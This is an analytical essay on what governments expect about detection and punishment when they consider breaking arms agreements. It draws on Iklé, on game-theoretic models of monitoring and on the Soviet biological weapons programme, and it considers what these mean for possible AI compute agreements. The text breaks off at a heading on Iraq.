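# Whether states expect violations of AI agreements to go undetected or ignored

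## What must a government believe before it breaks an arms agreement?

An arms agreement is a promise between states, usually rivals, to limit or give up certain weapons or military activities. Its purpose, according to the definition used in the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, is to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and less costly to prepare for. No court or police force can reliably enforce such a promise. A government considering whether to break one has to guess whether the other side will find out and whether it will do anything if it does.

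States would have to make the same guesses under an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals from researchers and officials would have states declare their large training runs, the long computations on specialised chips that produce an AI model. Others would set a training-compute threshold, a limit on the total computation (or "compute") used to train one model. States would have to declare runs above the limit or would be barred from carrying them out. The most sweeping proposals would halt work on the most capable systems. Still others would restrict only military uses, for instance by keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands. Governments discuss AI with one another, but as of October 2026 no AI agreement with working verification binds rival powers. Any study of how states would behave under one has to start with older agreements on nuclear weapons,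 missiles, biological weapons and radars.

A **violation** is conduct forbidden by an agreement that is in force and binds the state concerned. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up missile defence of their whole territory, required each side to put its early-warning radars on the edge of the country, facing outward. The Soviet Union violated it by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia that was 700 km from the nearest border and did not face outward, as Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) describe in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. Preparing to do something forbidden is often not a violation. Ifft points out in *Witness for the Prosecution*, an article on who should judge compliance, that the drafters of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has still not entered into force, chose to prohibit nuclear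 explosions but deliberately did not prohibit preparations for them. Violations also vary greatly in seriousness, and Ifft's examples range from missed deadlines and paperwork errors to breaches that could upset a regional military balance.

**Monitoring** means collecting information about what a state is doing, by any means. **Verification** means using that information to judge whether the state is keeping the agreement. For example, a seismic station monitors by recording a tremor, and a government verifies by studying the record and concluding that a bomb caused it. Ifft stresses that verification is a political judgement, and that field inspectors under the American–Soviet treaties did not make it but could only report an "ambiguity", not a "violation". **National technical means** are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, which it uses without the other side's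 help. The standard example is an American satellite photographing a Russian missile base.

A **response** is whatever other states do about a violation they have detected, and it may be very little. When Hitler openly renounced the disarmament clauses of the Versailles Treaty in 1935, Britain and France only protested. Stronger responses include sanctions, a matching arms buildup and military force.

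The **detection probability** is the would-be violator's estimate of the chance that a violation will come to light in time to matter. The **response probability** is its estimate of the chance that a detected violation will bring a response severe enough to matter. These estimates may be far from the true chances, so a government may break an agreement because it underestimates a capable inspectorate, or comply because it believes a bluff.

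### Iklé's question

In 1960, the debate over a proposed ban on nuclear tests was largely about whether Western instruments could tell a Soviet underground explosion from an earthquake. Fred Charles Iklé, then at the American research institute RAND and later head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought detection was half of the problem. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh what he gains by cheating. Iklé (1961), in *After Detection*, brought the argument to the readers of *Foreign Affairs*.

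Iklé's article was quoted long after it appeared, often as a slogan. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, complains that opponents of arms control treat the title as a rhetorical question, although Iklé meant it as a real one and tried to answer it. In the key passage, which Roberts reprints, Iklé argues that even when detection is very likely, a government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". A violator can frighten or coax the other side out of reacting, find a way around the penalty (such as another supplier when the first cuts off trade), or accept the penalty and carry on. A state that wants to deter cheating therefore has to study how a violator might escape punishment as carefully as it studies how it might avoid detection.

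Iklé then went through what could actually happen to a violator who was caught, under four heads.

He considered world opinion first and had little faith in it. People forget, and he doubted that indignation could quickly lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator. For opinion to matter at all, the public had to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial.

The injured country can also respond politically, including with economic and diplomatic sanctions, which Iklé thought had some use. Sanctions would matter more to a cautious government than to an adventurous one, but the adventurous one is more likely to cheat. Iklé also expected sanctions to fade, because the injured country has other business with the violator and may not want to risk promising long-term policies to punish something already done. International organisations could help keep up the pressure, but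 the violator could also exploit their weaknesses. He thought political and economic measures would probably not last without military ones to back them up.

The third kind of consequence is military action that restores the balance as it would have stood with no agreement. If one side secretly tests, for example, the other resumes testing. Iklé observed that this barely deters cheating. If the secret tests go unnoticed, the cheat gets a better warhead and a lead. If the other side notices, the agreement collapses and the cheat is roughly where it would have been had it never signed. Iklé put the cheat's reasoning as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The collapse does hurt a government that values the agreement for its own sake, but a government that signed only for tactical reasons loses nothing, so even a high probability of detection makes cheating only slightly less attractive to it.

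The remaining measures go beyond restoration. Iklé meant that the violation should change how the injured country sees the violator, so that it stops giving the violator the benefit of the doubt, drops negotiated restraint as a basis for the relationship, and spends more on arms than it would have without a treaty. He did not mean a punitive strike, which two nuclear-armed powers could hardly contemplate. The violator then has to weigh a short-term gain against the risk of being militarily worse off for years. Iklé thought this the most promising deterrent, but also the most burdensome for those who have to carry it out. They must show in advance that they would accept the "double sacrifice" of a heavier defence burden and the danger of a sharper arms race.

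Iklé had good reason to doubt that democracies would respond to a violation. The costs of responding fall on taxpayers who have just heard that the treaty made them safer. He expected part of the public to oppose any military answer because it raised the risk of nuclear war, and the rest to lose interest. Each step of the response needs years of public support at home and among allies, over an event that is receding into the past, so a violator who understands this can wait for that support to fade. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) later made the related point that a technical problem stays solved once it is solved, whereas political progress can be reversed almost overnight.

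Roberts, writing when Iraq and North Korea were the main cases, found mixed support for Iklé's pessimism about responses to violations. Iklé had not foreseen how many tools would appear: standing inspectorates, review conferences, sanctions aimed at particular firms, and a Security Council whose permanent members had all joined the main treaties. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were instrumental in moving North Korea's leaders during the nuclear crisis of the 1990s, though this was his interpretation of their thinking, not a record of it. Other changes have made a response harder. Most members of a large treaty are in no danger from any given violator. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's. Restoring the old balance is sometimes not an option either. The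 United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and was not going to rebuild them in response to Russia keeping some. Roberts found that few violators had returned to compliance without a change of government, which is close to what Iklé feared.

### Three ways of expecting to get away with it

People often say that a state broke an agreement because it "thought it could get away with it". The phrase covers at least three different expectations.

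A government may expect its violation to go undetected. Germany's violations of the Versailles disarmament clauses in the 1920s were largely secret, and so was the uranium enrichment programme that North Korea pursued while taking benefits under its 1994 agreement with the United States. Better satellites and more intrusive inspections address this expectation directly.

A government may instead expect that others will see something but be unable to prove what it is. Koch and colleagues remark that making a violation look ambiguous can be easier than finding one. The forbidden act may closely resemble a permitted one. Treaties allow defensive work on biological weapons and forbid offensive work, for example, and Roberts calls the line between them murky. The treaty text may also be open to two interpretations, or the breach may depend on intention, which no sensor records. Even a state that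 has proof may be unwilling to show it, because doing so would tell the violator which satellite or intercepted telephone line revealed the breach. Ifft suggests that intelligence services could direct international inspectors to a suspicious site without explaining how they learned of it, but concedes that an unexplained tip carries less weight.

Even a detected violation is less likely to draw a response if other governments doubt the evidence. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but failed to persuade many friendly governments. Roberts thinks this "Yellow Rain" affair left a lasting distrust of American evidence. He adds that disputing the evidence is also convenient for a government that does not want to join in punishing a violator.

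The remaining expectation is that others will detect and prove the violation but then ignore it or respond in a way the violator can accept. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk despite the likelihood of detection because its leaders assumed that the American response would be acceptable. Deterring a government that believes this would require changing the response it expects, which more sensors would not do.

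One government may hold all three expectations, planning to hide the work, call it innocent when it is discovered, and then rely on everyone's fatigue. But a violator doesn't need any of them. It may expect to be caught and punished and still think the violation worthwhile, a possibility that Koch and colleagues ask about in each of their cases. It must believe only that the gain outweighs the likely penalty, and how the probabilities of detection and punishment affect that judgment is a question for a formal model. It helps to separate the three expectations because they call for different remedies. Clearer treaty language and inspectors whom everyone trusts make violations harder to deny, but they do little against a violator who has correctly noticed that nobody wants a confrontation.

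### How anyone knows what a government believed

Iklé reasoned about what a rational violator would think, before there was much of a record to check his reasoning against. Testing the idea requires evidence of what real governments expected, and each kind of evidence has its own weakness.

Archives are the best evidence of what a government believed, because officials wrote the papers before they knew how things would turn out. But governments release these papers late and only in part. Even in the United States, a 1982 White House directive that set up a "Red Team" to imagine how the Soviet Union might evade its treaties stayed secret until 1991, and it records American guesses about Soviet thinking rather than the thinking itself. More secretive governments release less. Officials planning something illegal may avoid writing it down, and those who do write may be telling a superior what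 he wants to hear.

Memoirs and later interviews can give the motive that a memorandum leaves out, but they come from people who know how events turned out and have reputations to protect. A former minister has reason to remember that he foresaw the reaction or argued against the scheme.

Captured records are especially useful because the government concerned did not choose what to release. What gets captured depends on war and chance, and the victor then decides what to translate and publish. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, had access to both documents and detained officials. It concluded that Saddam Hussein meant to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, mainly with Iran in mind. Yet Koch and colleagues think that his reasons for letting the world believe he had kept the weapons may never be known.

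A government's conduct is the most plentiful evidence of what it believes, and the easiest to misread. Concealment suggests that a government fears a response, and building in the open suggests that it does not, but the same act usually fits more than one belief. Through the 1990s, for example, Iraq filed false and incomplete declarations, kept inspectors out of buildings and destroyed prohibited items with no one there to verify it. Washington, London and others took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding large stocks. After the 2003 invasion, coalition forces found that virtually all of the weapons were gone, and that Iraq had destroyed most of the undeclared ones soon after the 1991 war. Iraq's obstruction did violate its obligations, but foreign governments were wrong to infer that Baghdad was counting on inspectors not to find its arsenal, because it had hardly any arsenal left.

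## How do the chances of detection and of punishment combine?

A violator loses only if other states discover what it did and then respond severely enough to hurt. Call the detection probability p and the response probability q. Because q is the chance of a response to a violation that others already know about, the chance of ending up punished is p multiplied by q. Let G stand for the gain from cheating undisturbed and C for the loss if a serious response comes, each compared with simply keeping the agreement. On average, cheating pays when

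(1 − pq)G > pqC

Suppose that G is 100 and C is 200. If a government faces excellent monitoring (p = 0.9) and a hesitant opponent (q = 0.3), cheating carries a 27 per cent chance of punishment. Its expected payoff from cheating is 73 − 54 = +19, so it cheats. If the monitoring is mediocre but the opponent is firmer, with p and q both at 0.6, the chance of punishment rises to 36 per cent. The expected payoff falls to 64 − 72 = −8, so the government complies, even though a violation is less likely to be detected.

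With these stakes, deterrence requires pq to exceed one third, or G/(G + C) in general. When q is 0.3, monitoring alone cannot deter cheating, because even certain detection leaves the cheat with an expected payoff of +10. Raising q from 0.3 to 0.4 while p stays at 0.9 changes the expected payoff from +19 to −8. The formula also captures Iklé's complaint about responses that only restore the old balance. Such responses make C roughly zero, so cheating is worthwhile unless punishment is certain.

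The rule is crude because it takes G and C as given. In a real agreement, the main penalty is often the loss of the agreement, and the monitoring state must also find the agreement worth keeping.

### A deal that both sides would keep

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models both of these features. State A monitors state B, which might arm, and the two bargain over something they both want, worth 1 in every period. In each period, A either makes B an offer or takes a costly step, such as war, sanctions or counter-arming, that ends the bargaining in conflict. B decides whether to allow inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If B accepts, it then decides in secret whether to invest in new arms. A successful investment becomes public at once, because B benefits from revealing its strength and demanding more. If the investment fails,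 B must invest again to retry, and A may meanwhile detect the attempt.

Without a deal, B arms, and A either puts up with it or fights. Under a deal, B refrains and A makes it more generous offers in return. If A catches B investing, the generosity stops and both go back to behaving as if there were no deal. A deal without inspections, in which A relies on its national technical means and spies, is possible only if

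δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The values in the table are invented for illustration. When a payoff next period is worth 0.95 of the same payoff today, a prize of 1 in every period is worth 20 in total, so W, V and S are all shares of 20.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Worth today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |
| λ | Chance that one period's investment produces the new arms | 0.10 |
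| k | Cost to B of one period's investment | 0.05 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| W | Value to B of its whole future once it has the new arms | 12 |
| V | Value to B of its whole future after A catches it | 6 |
| S | Surplus: what A and B together gain from having a deal | 1 |

The right side of the inequality is B's temptation. B gives up k now for a chance λ of being better off by W − V next period. With these numbers the temptation is −0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 6 = 0.52.

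The left side is what B risks. A can offer B at most the whole surplus S for complying, since A would do better with no deal than by offering more. B loses this reward if the investment succeeds, because B has then openly rearmed and ended the deal, or if the investment fails and A detects it. The chance of losing it is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ). For B to comply, 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90τ) must be at least 0.52, so τ must be at least about 0.50.

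If B arms slightly faster, so that λ is 0.15 and nothing else changes, τ must be about 0.82, and a fairly undemanding monitoring task becomes a hard one. Holding S at 1 is reasonable here because, with these numbers, A would fight rather than let B arm, and S is then the value that the conflict would destroy. The proofs in the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* show that S is different when A would tolerate the arming. The deal then saves only the money B would have spent on weapons, and that saving shrinks as arming gets faster.

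The punishment in this model is a return to the situation without an agreement, which Iklé thought was a weak punishment. It deters B here because B values what it gets from the agreement. If a government signed for tactical reasons and gets little from the agreement, S is close to zero and better monitoring hardly deters it.

Most arms agreements bind both sides, and the appendix includes a version in which A can arm too. Both governments' rewards then come out of the same surplus. If each faced the temptation in the example, a surplus of 1 could not sustain the deal even with perfect monitoring. The surplus would have to be 2 for the requirement to return to about 0.50 on each side.

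### When the response is in doubt

Coe and Vaynman assume that A punishes any cheating it detects. They check that this threat is credible, in the sense that neither government could gain by departing from the punishment on its own. But when A catches a failed attempt, B is still unarmed and there is still a surplus to share. Both governments would do better by ignoring the attempt and continuing the agreement, and a violator may be counting on this.

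Coe and Vaynman do not model that doubt, but one change to their algebra brings it in. Let B believe that a detected attempt will end the deal only with probability q, and that otherwise the deal will continue as before. When an attempt fails, B's chance of losing its reward is then τq instead of τ, and the condition becomes

δ[λ + τq(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

In the original example, τq must now be at least about 0.50. If B thinks there is an even chance of a response, τ must be about 0.99, or almost perfect monitoring. If B puts the chance at 0.4, even perfect monitoring is not enough. With faster arming (λ = 0.15), q must be at least 0.82 even if A sees everything.

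Coe and Vaynman also assume that both governments know every quantity in the model except whether B has invested. Real governments have to guess at τ and q, so a deal can fail even when the true values satisfy the condition. Better sensors deter only to the extent that the other side knows about them, and intelligence services usually prefer to keep them secret.

### What else do inspectors learn?

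When satellites and spies don't provide the τ a deal needs, B can make up the difference by admitting inspectors. If the inspectors could learn only whether B was arming, B would have no reason to refuse them, because the deal leaves it better off. Coe and Vaynman prove that in this situation some level of access always supports a deal, and that the monitoring never has to be perfect. If B were certain to be caught, it would be certain to lose its reward. That is more than enough to deter it, so a lower chance of detection also works.

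The proof assumes that periods are short, so that B cannot make much progress before A reacts. In the example above, once λ passes about 0.175, B would cheat even if inspectors detected every violation, because its chance of finishing within a single period is too high. For weapons that a state can build very quickly, how fast A reacts matters as much as what it can detect.

A real inspector who checks that a base holds no banned missiles also sees how the base is laid out and guarded. Access that proves compliance can therefore also reveal secrets useful to an enemy, a problem Coe and Vaynman call the **transparency–security trade-off**. They argue that it is the main reason arms control is so rare.

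The trade-off adds a second condition for a deal with inspections. Write F for what A could expect from a conflict begun while B is open to inspectors. The deal is possible only if

1 + δF − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The left side adds up what the two governments could get by walking out. The 1 is the current period's prize, which they have already divided. The term δF is A's prospect if it turns on B next period using what the inspectors have taught it. The remaining terms are B's prospect if it expels the inspectors and arms openly. The right side is everything there is to share, 20 in the example, and if the two walk-out values add up to more than that, no division can satisfy both. (The earlier condition still applies, with τ now including what inspectors see.)

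In the example, A could expect 13 from a conflict with B if B had stayed closed to inspectors. Inspections can raise that figure to about 13.45 before the second condition fails. If verifying B's compliance takes enough access to raise it to 14, the two governments make no deal, although both would be better off with one.

The severity of the trade-off depends on how much access verification needs and what else is at the site. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow, hard to disguise and confined to a few large plants. Weapons work is small and quick and can pass for conventional explosives testing at many military bases, so inspectors would have to visit those bases. Equipment with both civilian and military uses also tends to require closer inspection, and AI chips have both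 uses.

British official papers from between the world wars record a fear that inspections would expose military weakness. In 1932 the Admiralty warned the cabinet that inspections might reveal stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers worried that France would then stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it. Britain resisted inspections, and the great powers reached no agreement on land or air forces. But they limited large warships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, and the Admiralty thought inspection of these "clearly unnecessary".

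The negotiations on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles, show that governments can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors the same access to American secrets. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Everyone understood that Moscow could still hide some violations.

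A government's refusal of inspections is poor evidence that it expects to cheat undetected. In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B stays closed when there is no deal, even though state A knows B is arming, because openness would weaken B in a conflict. Iraq's leaders similarly believed in the 1990s that inspections would help the United States overthrow them.

Coe and Vaynman's cases cover the arms races behind almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures how important the cases are, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Their evidence about what governments believed is also uneven. They have internal papers for Britain and the United States, but rely mainly on occasional public statements for Soviet thinking in the early Cold War.

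### Do governments calculate at all?

The discussion so far has been about violations that a government chooses after weighing what it might gain and lose. In *On Compliance*, the American lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) thought such decisions were infrequent. They traced most apparent violations to ambiguous treaty language, states' inability to do what they promised, and the time that large changes take. In their view, officials follow a treaty in force as they follow other rules, and an official who proposes breaking it outright must work hard to persuade others.

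They found ambiguity on both sides of the Cold War. They considered every Soviet arms control violation that Washington alleged to be debatable, except the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States put opaque shelters over missile silos during construction, although it had promised not to conceal them deliberately from Soviet monitoring. As for incapacity, they doubted that all the Soviet successor states had the money and expertise to destroy the weapons the Soviet Union had agreed to give up.

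Chayes and Chayes also argued that treaties can survive a lot of non-compliance, much as police tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years but never seriously tried to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If most non-compliance is like this, raising the chances of detection and punishment will do little to reduce it, and governments should focus on clearer drafting, technical help and talking through disputes.

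The evidence that deliberate violations are rare is thin. Chayes and Chayes appeal mainly to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two hundred years of American history in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure overall compliance, and they assume a tendency to comply as a working assumption. Incapacity explains little where a treaty simply forbids something, because, as they say, any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

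Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, called this view "managerial" and disputed its implications. They accepted that states mostly comply and that enforcement is rare, but asked which treaties states choose to sign. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals. She attends concerts there and in a rival district that made no cuts, and is pleased to hear about the same small number of wrong notes in each. She overlooks the possibility that her own district's orchestras have switched to easier music. States similarly avoid agreements they expect others to break, so good compliance may show only that the agreements require little.

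Downs and his co-authors measure a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries would each impose tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Deeper cuts need longer suspensions because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a shallow treaty is one where W − V is small.

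The record of arms treaties gives this argument some support. The SALT II agreement of 1979 cut launchers and bombers but, by Downs and colleagues' count, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They concede that the 1987 missile treaty and the later cuts in conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons were deeper, but argue that the Soviet system that would otherwise have built the weapons no longer existed. This explanation fits the later treaties better than the 1987 one, which was signed four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

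Downs and colleagues' best counterexample to the managerial view is the Washington naval agreement of 1922. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced, and neither ambiguity nor incapacity explains the excess. They cite the historian Robert Kaufman, who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and that domestic politics limited its response to those it knew of or suspected. The chances of detection (p) and punishment (q) were therefore both low in fact, but this evidence concerns American conduct and doesn't show what Japan expected. The case also qualifies Coe and Vaynman's account of the naval limits. In 1932 the Admiralty believed it would notice any large excess, but accepted that it would miss small ones.

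A more specific dispute is whether detection can deter without punishment. In another work, which Downs and colleagues quote, Chayes and Chayes argue that a high probability of discovery would deter a deliberate violator whatever the prospect of sanctions, because discovery reduces the benefit of cheating. The opening rule leaves this out, since under it a cheat who is discovered but not punished keeps all of G. If discovery instead wipes out the gain, the government with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 expects 10 − 54 = −44 rather than +19. Without sanctions, however, it still expects +10, so it will comply only if the violation costs more than 10 to carry out. Discovery can therefore deter by itself when most of the gain depends on secrecy and cheating is expensive. It does much less to deter a government whose new weapons will be just as useful once everyone knows about them.

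### False alarms and divided governments

In Coe and Vaynman's model, A may miss cheating but never sees cheating that isn't there. They acknowledge in a footnote that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a government that complies may be punished anyway, but they expect a modest rate to leave their main results intact. The opening rule suggests that even a modest rate can matter when deterrence is only just working. With p and q at 0.6, cheating was worth −8 and compliance was worth zero. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, and other states respond to it as they would to a real violation, compliance is worth −0.1 × 0.6 × 200 = −12, which is worse than cheating. Cheating becomes the better choice once the false-alarm rate exceeds about 7 per cent.

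More sensitive monitoring can make this worse if it raises both the chance of detection, p, and the rate of false alarms. False alarms also lower the chance of punishment, q, because governments that have heard mistaken accusations will hesitate to act on the next one.

An innocent activity can look like a violation even to a careful observer. In the 1980s the Reagan administration had lawyers check each test of its space-based missile defence programme against detailed internal rules, to keep it within the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The rules were secret, and outside observers could not see some of the design limits that made a test lawful. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

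The models also treat each government as a single actor with one set of interests. Officials who want a weapon may get the budget and the prestige, while the cost of sanctions falls on other ministries and the public. Their private G is then large and their private C small. These same officials may also advise the leadership on whether anyone will notice a violation. Officials and leaders can also disagree about inspections. According to the memoirs and Politburo accounts that Coe and Vaynman use, Soviet leaders in the 1980s overruled their generals after concluding that they were resisting inspectors mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

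The state that has to respond is also divided. Its president may want to punish a violation when its legislature won't fund a response, or its allies may prefer to keep trading with the violator. A would-be violator estimating q is therefore largely forecasting another country's domestic politics.

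## Which violators expected to stay hidden?

A government that is sure it can keep a violation secret has little reason to worry about the response. The Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea each hid weapons work, and outsiders eventually found out about all three. It is harder to establish how much each government had counted on secrecy.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up its germ weapons in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Moscow opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons until 1971. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Communist Party's Central Committee decided at the end of that year to expand the Soviet programme massively. The programme had existed since 1928 and had relied on germs found in nature. Its scientists would now use genetic engineering to make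 bacteria that resist antibiotics and viruses that evade vaccines. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and the entire Soviet programme violated it once it came into force in March 1975.

Outsiders had few ways of finding it. Britain's draft had provided for on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators removed this, leaving each side with its national technical means and its spies. A satellite could easily photograph the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a germ-weapons laboratory has almost no distinctive features from the air. Smithson explains in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that peaceful and military work are hard to tell apart even inside the building, because laboratories and fermenters used for medicine and food can also be used for a weapons programme.

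Moscow used this resemblance as cover. Much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian biotechnology organisation, and many of its plants did make veterinary and pharmaceutical products. By Smithson's count, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. Most of the staff did not know its full purpose. In slides for CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg describes a system of cover stories, or "legends". Local people were told that an institute did civilian work, and some staff were told that it did defensive military work. Only staff with the highest clearance were told that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance.

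Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, believes that the Soviet leadership expected its biological weapons programme to stay secret. One of the six factors he lists behind the decision is a "high probability" that the programme could be kept secret. He inferred this, as the Soviet documents from the time are still classified, and he concedes that the precise deliberations of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, are unknown. His information comes largely from Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to hear about decisions at that level.

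The closest thing to direct testimony comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978. He recalled in his memoirs that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wanted to sign the convention for propaganda purposes, and that the military saw no harm in it because, without international controls, nobody would know what it was doing. If accurate, this account clearly shows that the military expected to avoid detection. But it is a defector's recollection of what other people thought, published in the 1980s while Washington was accusing Moscow of violating the convention.

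The leaders thought they could have the weapons because the programme would be secret, but that does not explain why they wanted them. According to Zilinskas, much of the pressure came from Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics for decades, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. The general in charge of the existing programme, Yefim Smirnov, had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Both men stood to gain from expanding the programme whether or not it stayed hidden.

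#### The belief that America was cheating

Many people in the Soviet germ-warfare programme heard that the United States had never stopped its own. The KGB briefed scientists from the secret laboratories on this and told them the Soviet Union had to keep up. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured former American germ-warfare buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known from raw reports that the American programme was over. They may not have passed this on, and military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped secure funding for new weapons.

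American agencies had encouraged the mistake. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, they used a double agent to claim that it still had a covert germ-weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme.

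The timing is suggestive, but it is uncertain whether the deception affected the Soviet decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarizes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 book, reports their view that the deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that it did not affect the decision. None of the people he interviewed had heard of the deception, and he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he obtained. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence of what influenced the leadership in 1971.

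A government that thinks its rival is cheating has less reason to value the agreement. It may also conclude that cheating is easy to hide. Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American programme, and an official who believed the programme existed could have taken that failure as evidence that such work can be hidden well.

#### From secrecy to denial

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, in a district downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for more than a decade. By Leitenberg's count, the Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the Biological Weapons Convention or destroying détente. In *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a booklet from the 1980s, the Defense Intelligence Agency flatly accused Moscow of violating the convention.

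The United States suspected a violation but had little proof. Tainted meat can also cause anthrax, and the United States made its accusations alongside the "Yellow Rain" charges, which many friendly governments doubted. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, describe Western intelligence on the programme as meagre and often dubious for the 1970s, and only a little better for the 1980s.

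The best evidence that Soviet leaders took the chance of detection into account comes from 1986, when Moscow expected negotiations on a chemical weapons ban to bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. In November the Politburo began to discuss "special problems", its euphemism for germ weapons. It drew up a timetable for destroying the stockpiles and the equipment that filled the weapons, but let advanced research continue. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained one extension after another, and Leitenberg thinks destruction did not begin until late 1989. The prospect of inspections thus led the leaders to plan the removal of the most incriminating evidence and keep the work they could most easily pass off as defensive.

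Firm proof came from one person, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains internal Soviet papers from the following months that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, had collected. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the West and telling it that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet claims never to have had biological weapons, and the Foreign Ministry gave way the next day.

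The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev a history of the programme that Hoffman calls very selective. In August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze assured US Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons. In his talking points, headed *Biological weapons*, he acknowledged that his country's "credibility and prestige" were at issue.

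By this time Shevardnadze and his colleagues could hardly have hoped that the programme would stay secret, since they were answering questions based on Pasechnik's debriefing. Their conduct suggests that they were relying on denial. They may also have noticed that their accusers wanted little publicity. According to Leitenberg's slides for CISSM, the American and British governments asked to settle the matter quietly and did not want to weaken Gorbachev further.

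American and British experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious. A second senior official, Biopreparat deputy director Ken Alibek, defected in 1992. The Los Angeles Times' *Russia Admits It Violated Pact on Biological Warfare* (1992) reported that Russia admitted that September to having violated the convention until March of that year. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again said that the programme was purely defensive. The expanded programme had run for nearly 18 years before Pasechnik defected, and the convention was in force for more than 14 of them.

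### Iraq before and after 1995

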